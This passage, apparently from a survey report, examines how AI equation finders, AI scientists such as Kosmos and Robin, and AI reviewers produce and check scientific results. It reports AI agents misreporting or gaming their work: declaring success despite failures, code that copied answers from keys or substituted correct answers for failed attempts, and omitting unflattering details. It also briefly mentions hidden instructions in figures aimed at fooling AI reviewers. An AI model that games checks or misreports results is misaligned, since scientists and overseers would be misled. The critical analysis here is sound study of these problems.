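| Net growth, untreated | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Division rate with the drug | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Net growth with the drug | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Size after 30 days of treatment | 22% of the original | 448% of the original |

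The drug shrinks one tumour while the other keeps growing, and growth curves recorded before treatment could not have shown which tumour would shrink. Each curve depends only on the difference between the two rates, so even more frequent or more accurate counts could not determine the rates separately.

A different kind of measurement would. A biologist could stain a sample for cells that are copying their DNA, which gives an estimate of the division rate. Another way is to grow many cultures from single cells and count how many die out. If every cell divides or dies independently at the rates above, the chance q that a cell's descendants all eventually die satisfies

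q = (death rate + division rate × q²) / (death rate + division rate),

because the cell either dies first or produces two cells whose lines must both die out. The solution below 1 is the death rate divided by the division rate. This is 60% for the fast-dividing tumour and 33% for the slow-dividing one, so about a hundred cultures from each would tell them apart.

Other constants are identifiable in principle but not from the data a laboratory has. The body removes many drugs at a rate of VC/(K + C), where C is the drug's concentration, V is the maximum rate and K is the concentration at which the rate is half of V. At a concentration of 5, the rate with V = 10 and K = 100 differs by 2.4% from the rate with V = 20 and K = 200, which ordinary measurement error could hide. At a concentration of 200, the rates are 6.7 and 10. A doctor who assumed the wrong pair could let the drug build up in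 a patient on a high dose. *Read Before You Fit* (Banerjee, Rahman and Wachs, 2026) describes this as a general problem in biology, where several equations can fit the same sparse, noisy data while implying very different mechanisms, and tend to disagree most outside the observed range.

### From an equation to an experiment on cancer cells

One way around the problem is to treat a discovered equation as a source of experiments. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, published in May 2026, does this for a basic process in human cells. Its program builds an equation as a weighted sum of terms:

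1. A language model proposes about five new terms, based on a description of the problem and a record of which earlier terms the program kept.
2. The program fits a weight to every term by least squares.
3. It sets one weight at a time to zero, leaves the others unchanged, and records how much the squared error on validation data rises. This rise is the term's influence.
4. It keeps the six most influential terms and returns to step 1, exploring several branches of the search.

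Influence scores give the language model more guidance than a single error figure for the whole equation. Removing the scores raised the error from 0.0008 to 0.29 in a simulation of lung cancer treated with chemotherapy and radiotherapy.

In that simulation, the program also scored well without recovering the full equation, which had seven terms to find. In 12 of 25 runs it came close to recovering six of them, and in the other 13 it replaced the true growth terms with similar-looking functions such as a square root. No run found the seventh term, which makes the effect of radiation rise faster than the dose. The program's developers call this term's contribution negligible because the simulated doses went no higher than 2 grays. Based on the coefficients they give, the term accounts for a sixth of the radiation effect at 2 grays but half at 10 grays, a dose that some focused treatments reach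 in one session.

For the laboratory test, the researchers studied RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA and often pauses as it does so. They gave the program measurements of these pauses in human cells, along with the local DNA sequence, DNA packaging and methylation (small chemical tags on the DNA). The methylation terms in the resulting equation mostly had negative weights, which suggested that methylation within genes suppresses pausing. The same finding appeared in 7 of 10 runs on the original data and 6 of 10 on a second biological replicate.

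The researchers then treated human colorectal cancer cells with 5-azacytidine, a drug that removes methylation, and mapped the pauses again. Pausing became more frequent and stronger in both replicates, as expected if the hypothesis was right.

This is much stronger evidence than a fit to held-out data because the researchers changed the suspected cause themselves, but it is only one experiment with one drug. The p-values are extremely small (below 10⁻³²), but they come from comparing about 3,000 pause sites per condition, and sites in the same culture are not independent. The more relevant sample size for the treatment effect is two. The drug also enters RNA and stresses cells, so it could change pausing in some other way. The experiment tested only the direction of the effect, which a guess would get right half the time if methylation had any effect. The researchers describe the equation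 as an approximation that generates hypotheses, not as the exact mechanism. A useful next test would be to remove methylation another way, such as by switching off the enzymes that add it.

### Constraints taken from scientific text

Biologists know a great deal about mechanisms that they have never written as equations. In November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues introduced a system called P2C that extracts this knowledge from text and uses it to reject formulas before fitting them. A language model turns each sentence of a description into constraints of six types:

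- **Sign:** more of one quantity always speeds up, or always slows down, the growth of another.
- **Absence:** one quantity has no direct effect on another.
- **Saturation:** an effect levels off.
- **Joint interaction:** two quantities appear together in an equation.
- **Source:** production continues when nothing is present yet.
- **Positivity:** a quantity cannot fall below zero.

Suppose B is the number of bacteria, M is the number of immune cells, and a candidate equation is dB/dt = 2B − 3M. When B reaches zero, dB/dt is −3M, which would make the number of bacteria negative, so P2C rejects the equation. The equation dB/dt = 2B − 3MB passes because both terms are zero when there are no bacteria.

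The system accepts a constraint only if it can identify the supporting words, a separate language model judges that those words imply the constraint, and most repeated extractions produce it. It also removes constraints that contradict each other. The model that proposes equations receives the description and is told which constraints its rejected equations broke, but it does not receive the measurements or the full list of constraints.

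Banerjee and colleagues tested P2C on simulated data from four published models of inflammation and immune regulation. To judge the form of an equation separately from its constants, they refitted the constants to noise-free data and measured the remaining error. This error is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for an equation that does no better than always predicting the average. The table compares P2C with the best of three other language-model systems on each problem.

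| Model | P2C, no noise | Best rival, no noise | P2C, most noise | Best rival, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunster | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 1.605 |
| Baker | 0.0008 | 0.0027 | 0.0047 | 0.013 |
| Kumar | 0.032 | 0.0009 | 0.024 | 0.23 |
| Reynolds | 0.499 | 0.089 | 1.095 | 1.391 |

The constraints gave no consistent advantage with clean data, but P2C did best on all four problems when the data were noisiest, as one would expect if prior knowledge matters most when measurements are poor. On the Reynolds model, however, P2C's equation was still worse than predicting the average, even though the researchers had used that model to choose P2C's settings.

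A comparison with a version that skips the extraction step gives clearer evidence that the constraints caused the improvement. On the noisy Dunster data, the error was 2.30 without the constraints and practically zero with them. The language model may have remembered some of these equations, which date from 2004 to 2014, but it could have done so in both versions.

The test also favoured P2C because the researchers wrote the descriptions by hand from the papers that contained the true equations, so the text described the right mechanisms. Real biological literature includes mistakes and disagreements, and all three checks on a constraint would pass a false statement if a paper made it clearly. The researchers then applied P2C to measurements from an ultrasound treatment for arthritis, where it predicted held-out data better than its rivals. Its equations also broke fewer constraints, but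 this means little because P2C rejects equations that break constraints.

Constraints on an equation's form would not solve the tumour problem either. P2C could use a textbook sentence to require both division and death in the equation, but the growth curve would still determine only the difference between the two rates.

### What scientists found in Kosmos's reports

Unlike equation finders, AI scientists also explain what their results mean. Kosmos, which Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, takes a dataset and a research goal and alternates between analysing data and reading papers for up to 12 hours. Its developers say an average run involves about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Few scientists could check all of that, so the developers asked independent experts to assess 102 statements from three of its reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) give the results in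 *Kosmos*.

| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines evidence | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

The overall figure of 79.4% overstates the accuracy of Kosmos's interpretations, which are the statements that matter most for discovery. For example, an analysis may correctly show that two proteins rise together in diseased tissue, but the claim that one of them drives the disease is an interpretation. About four in ten of the 19 interpretations checked were wrong or unsupported. With so small a sample, the true share of accurate interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%.

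"Accurate" also has a limited meaning here. Repeating an analysis shows that the code produces the reported numbers, which is closer to verification than to validation. A reproducible correlation can still come from confounding, and a claim that matches the literature can be false because the literature is wrong.

### Robin and a drug for the ageing eye

Robin, an earlier system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, proposed a way to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common disease that gradually destroys central vision (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, *Robin*, 2025). The idea was to help a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris, and Robin suggested drugs that might do this. Human scientists tested some of its ideas in cells, and Robin analysed the data and proposed what to try next.

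One early candidate drug made cultured cells take up more debris. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the drug affected, and the experiment showed higher activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. In a later round, Robin proposed ripasudil, an eye drop that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Ripasudil also increased debris uptake.

These experiments confirmed that ripasudil changes the behaviour of cells in a dish. They did not test whether the change protects a retina, or whether poor clearance of debris causes patients' vision loss. The gene ABCA1 became more active after treatment, but to show that it causes the benefit, researchers would have to block it and see whether the benefit disappears.

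### When a mistake becomes evidence

A laboratory test can catch a wrong idea only if the idea reaches the laboratory as a hypothesis to be tested. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, September 2026) describes an AI chemistry agent that was checking whether a molecule had known side effects in the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small error and kept working. Mukherjee worries that when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision, it can affect which tools an agent uses and which evidence it considers.

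Longer chains of steps are more likely to contain an error. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and every step depends on the one before, it completes 20 steps without error only 67% of the time. In an article about agents in biology, Anthropic lists ordinary mistakes such as treating a partial genome as complete or mixing records from two genetic databases. An agent that treats a partial genome as complete could conclude that a virus has lost a gene when nobody has sequenced that part of its genome, and it might then try to explain the loss in later steps.

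The computational biologist Thomas Burger draws a related distinction for generative AI, which produces new data that resemble its training examples. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) summarises his analysis of ten possible uses. Screening drug candidates is relatively safe. An error wastes money or leaves a good drug untested, but every selected candidate still has to work in a real experiment. The danger is greater when researchers use generated data in place of measurements, for example to fill gaps or create a comparison group, because an invented feature then becomes part of the evidence.

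For example, suppose a study of 100 patients finds a difference between two treatments equal to one standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 32% of the time. A model trained on these patients' data then generates 900 artificial patients with the same averages and spread. If an analyst treats all 1,000 as real, the same difference becomes 3.2 standard errors and the calculated probability falls to 0.16%, even though no more patients have been treated.

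Burger thinks obvious fabrications are less of a problem than subtle changes to genuine data during processing, which a researcher would struggle to notice. Such changes can also hide a real effect. Some models do provide a warning. The developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, reported that it can invent structure in regions that have none, although its low confidence scores there can alert users. Burger accepts that a hallucination might lead to a real discovery, as laboratory accidents have, if researchers test it as rigorously as any other idea.

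### Anthropic's viral repeats

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company compared the system to CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool.

According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents worked for 21 hours and collected over 200,000 examples of reverse transcriptase, a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. From these they picked 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One of the 20, which became known as ART, consists of an already known reverse transcriptase, a partner gene beside it, and a long row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long.

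Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, argue that ordinary search software would have missed the repeats because it looks only for features specified in advance. According to records of the agents' work, Claude noticed them while reading the DNA sequence directly. The pattern appears to be real and active. Finding something odd among 200,000 enzymes is not surprising, but long, evenly spaced repeats almost never arise by chance. Human scientists also found that a *Staphylococcus* virus produces large amounts of RNA from the repeats during infection, in separate short pieces.

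A later version of Anthropic's announcement describes ART's function as still unknown, and nobody has shown that ART edits genes. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes when someone works out what the cluster does. The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang was more positive and called the work "genuinely intriguing".

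Biologists also dispute who found the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his unpublished doctoral work describes "essentially the same finding". Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that researchers say they have studied these structures since 2022. Mestre had stored drafts and analyses in a private Claude account, and he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations. Anthropic says it did not. Mestre says he cannot show that the company took his work, and he thinks it more likely that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human guidance than the word "autonomous" implies.

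Recul reports that Anthropic describes its own part as the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and says such systems do "grunt work" well when experts direct them. The choice of enzyme family was also important guidance, because biologists already knew that bacterial reverse transcriptases often work with partner genes and RNA.

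Outsiders cannot determine who found the repeats first while Mestre's work remains unpublished. Dated drafts would show what he knew and when, and Anthropic's training records could show whether Claude had any access to his work. The answer would affect who gets credit and the claim that Claude worked autonomously much more than it would affect the biology. If two groups found the repeats independently, that would be further evidence that the repeats are real.

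### Laboratory results and patients

Anthropic arranged a more independent test for another project, in which Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. Many drugs work this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. According to Anthropic, some of them bound several times more tightly than the best previously published result. Because outside firms ran the tests, selective measurement by the designer is a less likely explanation for the result. But the tests show only that a protein binds to its target. A drug must also reach the right tissue, last long enough to work, and avoid serious side effects.

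Evidence that a treatment works has to come from patients, and it takes far longer to collect. Suppose 30% of people with an eye disease would lose a certain amount of vision within two years, and a drug would reduce this to 20%. A trial would need about 290 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing this one drug would therefore take almost 600 people and at least two years. Ripasudil's long use in glaucoma provides some evidence about its safety, but little about whether it slows macular degeneration.

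In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast medicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution almost instantly and at negligible cost. An AI system can therefore generate huge numbers of candidates and let the checker discard the bad ones. In medicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, so people have to decide which few ideas to test. Zitnik and colleagues propose that scientists keep making that choice, while AI maintains a record linking every experimental result to the hypothesis behind it.

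## 2025–2026: How well people and AI reviewers catch the errors

The usual advice is to have a person review machine-found results before anyone acts on them. This helps only if the reviewer has a good chance of noticing a mistake and enough time to look for one. Scientists are now short of time, so some have begun to hand part of the reviewing to AI systems.

### Experts who see a wrong suggestion

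Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence that it is wrong. In 2023, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists who rated breast X-rays. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. Experience reduced the bias but did not remove it. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Those figures were 82% and 46% for the most experienced.

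Rating an X-ray takes much less time than assessing an equation, so a physicist who spends a week on a formula may do better. It is less clear how often scientists spend that time. In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists exchanged with ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, for example by asking for a check or a revision. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more expertise. The study cannot show how many of the other answers went unchecked, because scientists can also test answers outside the chat.

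### Students and a machine's surprises

Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes a classroom exercise that the non-profit AI institute ran with the University of Washington in spring 2026. Ten student teams spent several weeks using AutoDiscovery, an AI agent that proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them on the data. AutoDiscovery ranks the results by "Bayesian surprise", meaning how far the data departed from the model's predictions. Errors in the data also count as surprising, so they can rank near the top.

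One team gave the agent 24,000 simulated nuclear-reactor configurations. About half of its hypotheses were illogical, and the students found none worth pursuing. They blamed the agent's measure of surprise, which assumes that the data come from the real world. The agent produced about 15 possible leads from real reactor measurements. The students judged each for physical plausibility and checked the strongest against the literature.

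Another team used an agent to study ageing in lithium batteries. The agent found that the periodic tests engineers use to check a battery's health might wear it out. This was only a correlation, and cause and effect could be reversed if engineers test ageing batteries more often. To settle it, someone would have to take identical cells and vary only how often they are tested.

A third team was trying to insert a light-sensitive segment into proteins. AutoDiscovery suggested that the insertions worked when a few strong contacts, rather than many weak ones, held the segment in place. This rule matched every design the team had already tested in the laboratory. Testing new designs chosen by the rule would give stronger evidence.

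The exercise shows that students with relevant training can reject obviously bad hypotheses, but not how many subtle errors they missed, because nobody knew the right answers in advance. Ai2 also built the tool and chose which four projects to describe. A better experiment would plant known errors among the agent's findings and count how many the students caught.

### AI-written papers that passed review

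Peer reviewers see finished work, and AI-written papers have got past them. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe Agents4Science, held in October 2025, as the first conference with AI agents as both main authors and reviewers. People served as co-authors and co-reviewers. The papers covered fields from computer science to economics and biology, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*.

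One accepted paper came from a team that gave its agents four machine-learning research ideas. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that this paper passed both AI and human review, while the other three ideas failed during implementation or evaluation, so a reader of the conference papers would have seen only the success. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* also lists "overexcitement" as a recurring fault, in which the agents declared success despite obvious failures.

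In a larger assessment released in December 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories examined 135 papers written by nine AI agents and found integrity defects in 114, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*. No paper met all the criteria scientists had set, and only three of the agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. These reviewers were looking for integrity defects, whereas journal referees usually assume that researchers ran the experiments they describe.

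Editors also face more papers. In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, the journal editor who blogs as telescoper (2026) blames much of the increase at the *Open Journal of Astrophysics* on people who use AI to produce plausible but flawed articles quickly. He doesn't object to competent scientists using it to save time. The post discusses an estimate that more than half of recent astronomy papers had help from a language model, although very few declared it. The estimate compares how often certain words appear with a guess at how often they would have appeared without AI. It measures AI-assisted writing and can't by itself show whether the science is wrong.

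### A growing backlog

More results also create more checking work outside the journals. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time into more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists also reported substantial demand for ways to verify AI output.

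A backlog of untested hypotheses grows by the difference between how many are proposed and how many are tested. Suppose a laboratory can test five hypotheses a month. If its members think of six, the backlog grows by 12 a year. If AI raises that number to 20 and testing is no faster, the backlog grows by 180 a year. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has been less help at the laboratory bench, where most of these hypotheses would have to be tested.

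The survey measured what scientists believed about their own work. A longer list of ideas is not harmful in itself, and a laboratory with 200 ideas may find a better one to test than a laboratory with ten. Problems arise when people publish or build on untested ideas.

Theoretical work has a similar problem. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science. Within weeks, the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas. The two researchers could not keep up and estimated that a full review would take them months. They published the unedited output and asked how anyone can trust results that take longer to review than to produce.

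### 936 agents that reviewed one another

One response is to have AI agents do the reviewing. In November 2026, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and their colleagues published the largest test of this so far. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote studies, posted them on a shared server and reviewed each other's work. People supplied the computers, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the studies were about small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

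The reliability of the checks depended mainly on whether the reviewing agent worked from the code and data or only from the text.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Recalculate headline results from saved output files | Reproduced every claim tested |
| Read the text of 16 flawed drafts | Found the flaw in 11 |
| Read the text of the 16 corrected versions | Raised the same objection to 10 |
| Turn 156 major criticisms into code and run it | 77 overturned the main conclusion |
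| Turn 120 minor criticisms into code and run it | 24 overturned the main conclusion |

The text-only reviewers barely distinguished flawed drafts from corrected ones, objecting to 69% of the flawed versions and 63% of the corrected ones. If half of all drafts are flawed, an objection raises the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 52%. The corrected drafts openly described the limitation, and the reviewers treated the disclosure as a fault. An agent that edited the agents' own journal said the reviewers "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

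The same agent showed what access to code can do. When the reviewing panel stopped working because its credit had run out, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it had found a serious fault in each:

- One program checked its answers by looking them up in the answer key.
- Another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- The third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

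Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own study and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent withdrew the paper.

Running the code also showed that the reviewers often misjudged how serious their criticisms were. About half of the criticisms they called major did not overturn the main conclusion, while a fifth of those they called minor did. A criticism written as a script is therefore much more useful than one written in prose, because anyone can run it and see whether the conclusion still holds.

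As with Kosmos, the agents were weakest at interpretation, which recalculating a result does not check. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and described them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself, a mistake that recalculating the plot would not have caught.

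Many of the agents also used models from the same few families, so a reviewer could share the author's blind spots. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, cites a similar experience from a protein-design competition. A separate reviewer agent helped one team, but errors still got through because the agents shared assumptions.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes the agents' research as rigorous but in need of human guidance, though the evidence for rigour is mixed. On a ten-point scale for rigour, two Gemini models rated 202 of the studies about two points higher than comparable human papers. But these judges read only the text, and in another test all 21 text-only judge set-ups failed a simple check that used scrambled text. The overall advantage came from the first laboratory, which followed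 a structured procedure for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human papers.

### AI as a checker of published work

AI checkers do better when they look for definite mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 that searched published AI papers for errors in formulas, calculations, figures and tables. Human experts examined 316 of its reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. The other 53 were false alarms. The checker left out matters of judgement, such as whether a result was important, so the 83% applies only to errors with a clear right answer.

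*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) reports similar success in mathematics. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in a calculation he had long doubted, part of a proof in his own 2023 paper. The result is encouraging, but a tool whose flags were right only half the time would still get five out of five about once in 32 attempts. He also could not know how many mistakes the AI had missed.

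Authors may already be using such tools before they publish. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, reports AI checks for counterexamples to the claims in mathematics papers. The checks found a major error in 39 of 656 papers posted before August 2026 (5.95%) and in two of 137 posted in August and September (1.46%). The size of the drop is uncertain because these counts are small. The drop may also exaggerate the improvement if authors and checkers use similar models, because the remaining errors will be those that such models fail to detect.

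Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that agents have also found faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports that language models beat people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 99%. A journal can use such a score only if it also knows the rate of false alarms, because a checker that objected to every study would find every error.

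AI reviewers can also be deceived, as Ananya (2026) warns in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Torres describes published figures with hidden instructions meant to make AI reviewers give a favourable verdict. Developers can create a milder version of the problem by accident. The AI scientist in *ScientistTwo* (2026) improves its drafts using an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer, which is also one of the two AI reviewers that grade the results. High marks from ScholarPeer may only show that the system has learned to produce what ScholarPeer scores highly. The second reviewer had no part in the system's development, so its marks are better evidence, but they still come from an AI reviewer rather than an experiment.

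### The 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced in a widely shared post that Claude Opus 5.5 had found nearly 1,000 major errors in published astrophysics papers. A website listed 872 of them. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) replied that many of these were the AI's own mistakes, which human experts could spot quickly.

Part of the dispute is about scale. The post described an audit of 50,000 papers, but most received only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 alleged errors came from a closer examination of 659 papers, in which the AI reported an average of 1.3 major errors per paper. Such a high rate in some of the field's most cited work should have prompted a check of the AI's accuracy.

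Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few entries about papers Torrey knew. The first concerned a 2015 study of how the amount of heavy elements in galaxies changed over time. According to the AI, the study's simulations matched observations only because the researchers had mixed different calibrations, which are methods of converting a galaxy's light into an estimate of its composition. Torrey thought the claim of a match was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and he did not consider it an error. The AI's proposed correction relied heavily on one particular calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing because each calibration has known uncertainties.

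In this entry, the AI had presented a disagreement about wording and method as a mistake. Such a complaint can sound convincing to anyone who does not know how astronomers treat calibrations. An outsider could have confirmed a calculation error more easily.

Torrey checked only a few of the 872 entries, and he chose papers he knew, so his checks can't show what share of the entries is wrong. Experts could estimate that share to within about 14 percentage points by checking a random sample of 50. Durrett supports using AI to correct the literature, but points out that in this case people spent their time correcting the AI.

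### What a computer-checked proof settles

Mathematicians can check a proof without relying on anyone's judgement. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however persuasive it sounds.

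People still have to check that the formal statement matches what the author meant. Torres reports a gap between the theorem stated in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication and the version in its Lean code. The computer had checked the Lean version, so the check did not fully cover the theorem stated in the preprint. Torres also describes a project in which mathematicians are trying to extract a readable argument from a computer-checked proof that nobody yet understands. The proof is correct without a readable version, but people need one to learn from the proof.

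No proof assistant can check whether the assumptions behind an empirical claim hold in the physical world. For example, a computer can prove that the battery formula H = 0.03I² follows from a constant resistance of 0.03 ohms. When a cell ages and its resistance rises, the formula becomes wrong for that cell even though the proof is still valid, and someone has to measure an old cell to find this out. Equation finders that use theorem provers have the same limit.

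In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) give two more reasons why the mathematical approach does not carry over to science in general. Scientists have no agreed set of axioms, and even their best theories can conflict, as quantum mechanics and gravity do. Translating an informal problem into a formal one can also introduce errors that only a person would notice.

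Feedback is also much slower in the search for new materials and in medicine than in mathematics. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a quantum-mechanical calculation of a material's stability takes hours and gives only an indirect answer. Making the material can take months, and scientists then have to interpret the result, as they did with the A-Lab's X-ray patterns.

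### Who should do the checking?

Cornelio and colleagues want verification to be automatic and fast enough to keep up with machine-generated hypotheses. They point to the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $125 million spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one team supplied thruster data in pounds of force and another read them as newtons. A program that compared units would have caught the mismatch. They also argue that training language models on human ratings is no substitute for verification, because it rewards answers that look right to the raters. Their case is strongest where scientists already have a trusted theory. They acknowledge that existing systems for checking formulas against a theory work only for certain problems in the physical sciences.

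In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Dionizije Fa and Marko Culjak propose requiring agents to try to refute their own claims. They gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both could use only defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first found that the depression score was 0.045 points lower for every 10 additional units of vitamin D, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.068 points lower. The second estimated that the score was 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher.

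These results conflict less than they seem to. The second interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the link the first one found. The link is also tiny on a scale from 0 to 27. The example still supports Fa and Culjak's main point, because a reader who saw only one of the two reports would reach a different conclusion depending on which one it was.

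They propose that every claim from an agent come with its best attempt at refutation, since such attempts now cost almost nothing, and that journals require a package of code that reviewers can run. An existing system called POPPER already designs series of such tests. It converts each test's p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. One standard conversion is

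e = 1 / (2√p).

POPPER multiplies the e-values of successive tests. If it accepts a claim only when the product reaches 20, it will accept at most 5% of claims that have no real effect behind them, however many tests it runs. Two tests with p = 0.01 each have an e-value of 5, so their product is 25 and POPPER accepts the claim. If the second test has p = 0.25, its e-value is 1, so the product stays at 5 and POPPER needs more evidence. This limits the false positives an agent can produce by testing until it gets a good result, provided that the system counts every test. It does not solve confounding, because POPPER analyses existing databases and cannot run new experiments.

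Bisht and colleagues see AI as a "co-scientist", with people still responsible for at least one of four tasks: choosing the problem, operating the instruments, carrying out the experiments or interpreting the results. They argue that published papers leave out much of what laboratory workers know, including failed attempts and the signs that a measurement has gone wrong. They also asked 12 leading models for hypotheses in two fields and found that the answers were similar in meaning. If models also tend to agree about what is plausible, several AI reviewers may provide little more protection than one. Bisht and colleagues do not rule out autonomous AI scientists, but they think developers will have to change how they train the models.

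Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, goes further and proposes reversing the usual arrangement, so that people do the science and AI checks it ("AI in the loop"). AI's success at finding errors in formulas and calculations supports using it as a checker. But scientists would give up discoveries that agents could make on their own. Hosseini doubts that these discoveries would be worth the expense of verifying them, but he doesn't estimate their value or that expense.

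King defends full automation as a goal. In the 2000s, his group built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to decide between them, and revised the hypotheses based on the results. He argues that machines can already perform each part of the scientific process and that the remaining problem is to combine the parts. He supports the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims for AI systems capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and thinks it is ahead of schedule. He also warns that such systems could automate error, and wants rigorous evaluation, complete records and clear accountability.

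King argues that science suits AI because the physical world does not try to deceive anyone, even if experiments are noisy. This is a good reason to give AI systems access to experiments, and Fa and Culjak likewise expect automated laboratories to close the gap eventually. But people usually see an agent's report rather than the experiment, and agents have left unflattering details out of their reports. King's argument therefore depends on his demand for complete records.

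The main disagreement is whether better tools and more integration will be enough, as King expects, or whether the models themselves need different training, as Bisht and colleagues argue. To help settle this, researchers could give agents a well-equipped robot laboratory and a set of false but plausible hypotheses, then count how many the agents abandon after contrary results.

### What a human check requires

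A useful check starts with the logs and code. Luo and colleagues' AI auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the papers and 74% when it had the full record, and the agents' journal found its worst faults in the code. Human reviewers would probably benefit too, although neither result measured them.

Kirgis and colleagues needed more than a hundred hours to read their logs, so nobody can review every result of a large system this closely. Checking a random sample thoroughly may be better than skimming everything. If 20 of an agent's 200 findings are wrong, a reviewer who examines 20 at random has an almost 90% chance of including at least one wrong finding, and can then decide whether to trust the rest. A laboratory could also plant a few known errors to check whether its reviewers are still paying attention. To limit automation bias, reviewers could write down what they expect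 before they see the machine's answer.

The reviewer also needs to know the subject. Torrey could see that astronomers would not rely on a single calibration, while a computer scientist reading the same entry would have had to trust the AI. Work that combines several fields may need more than one reviewer.

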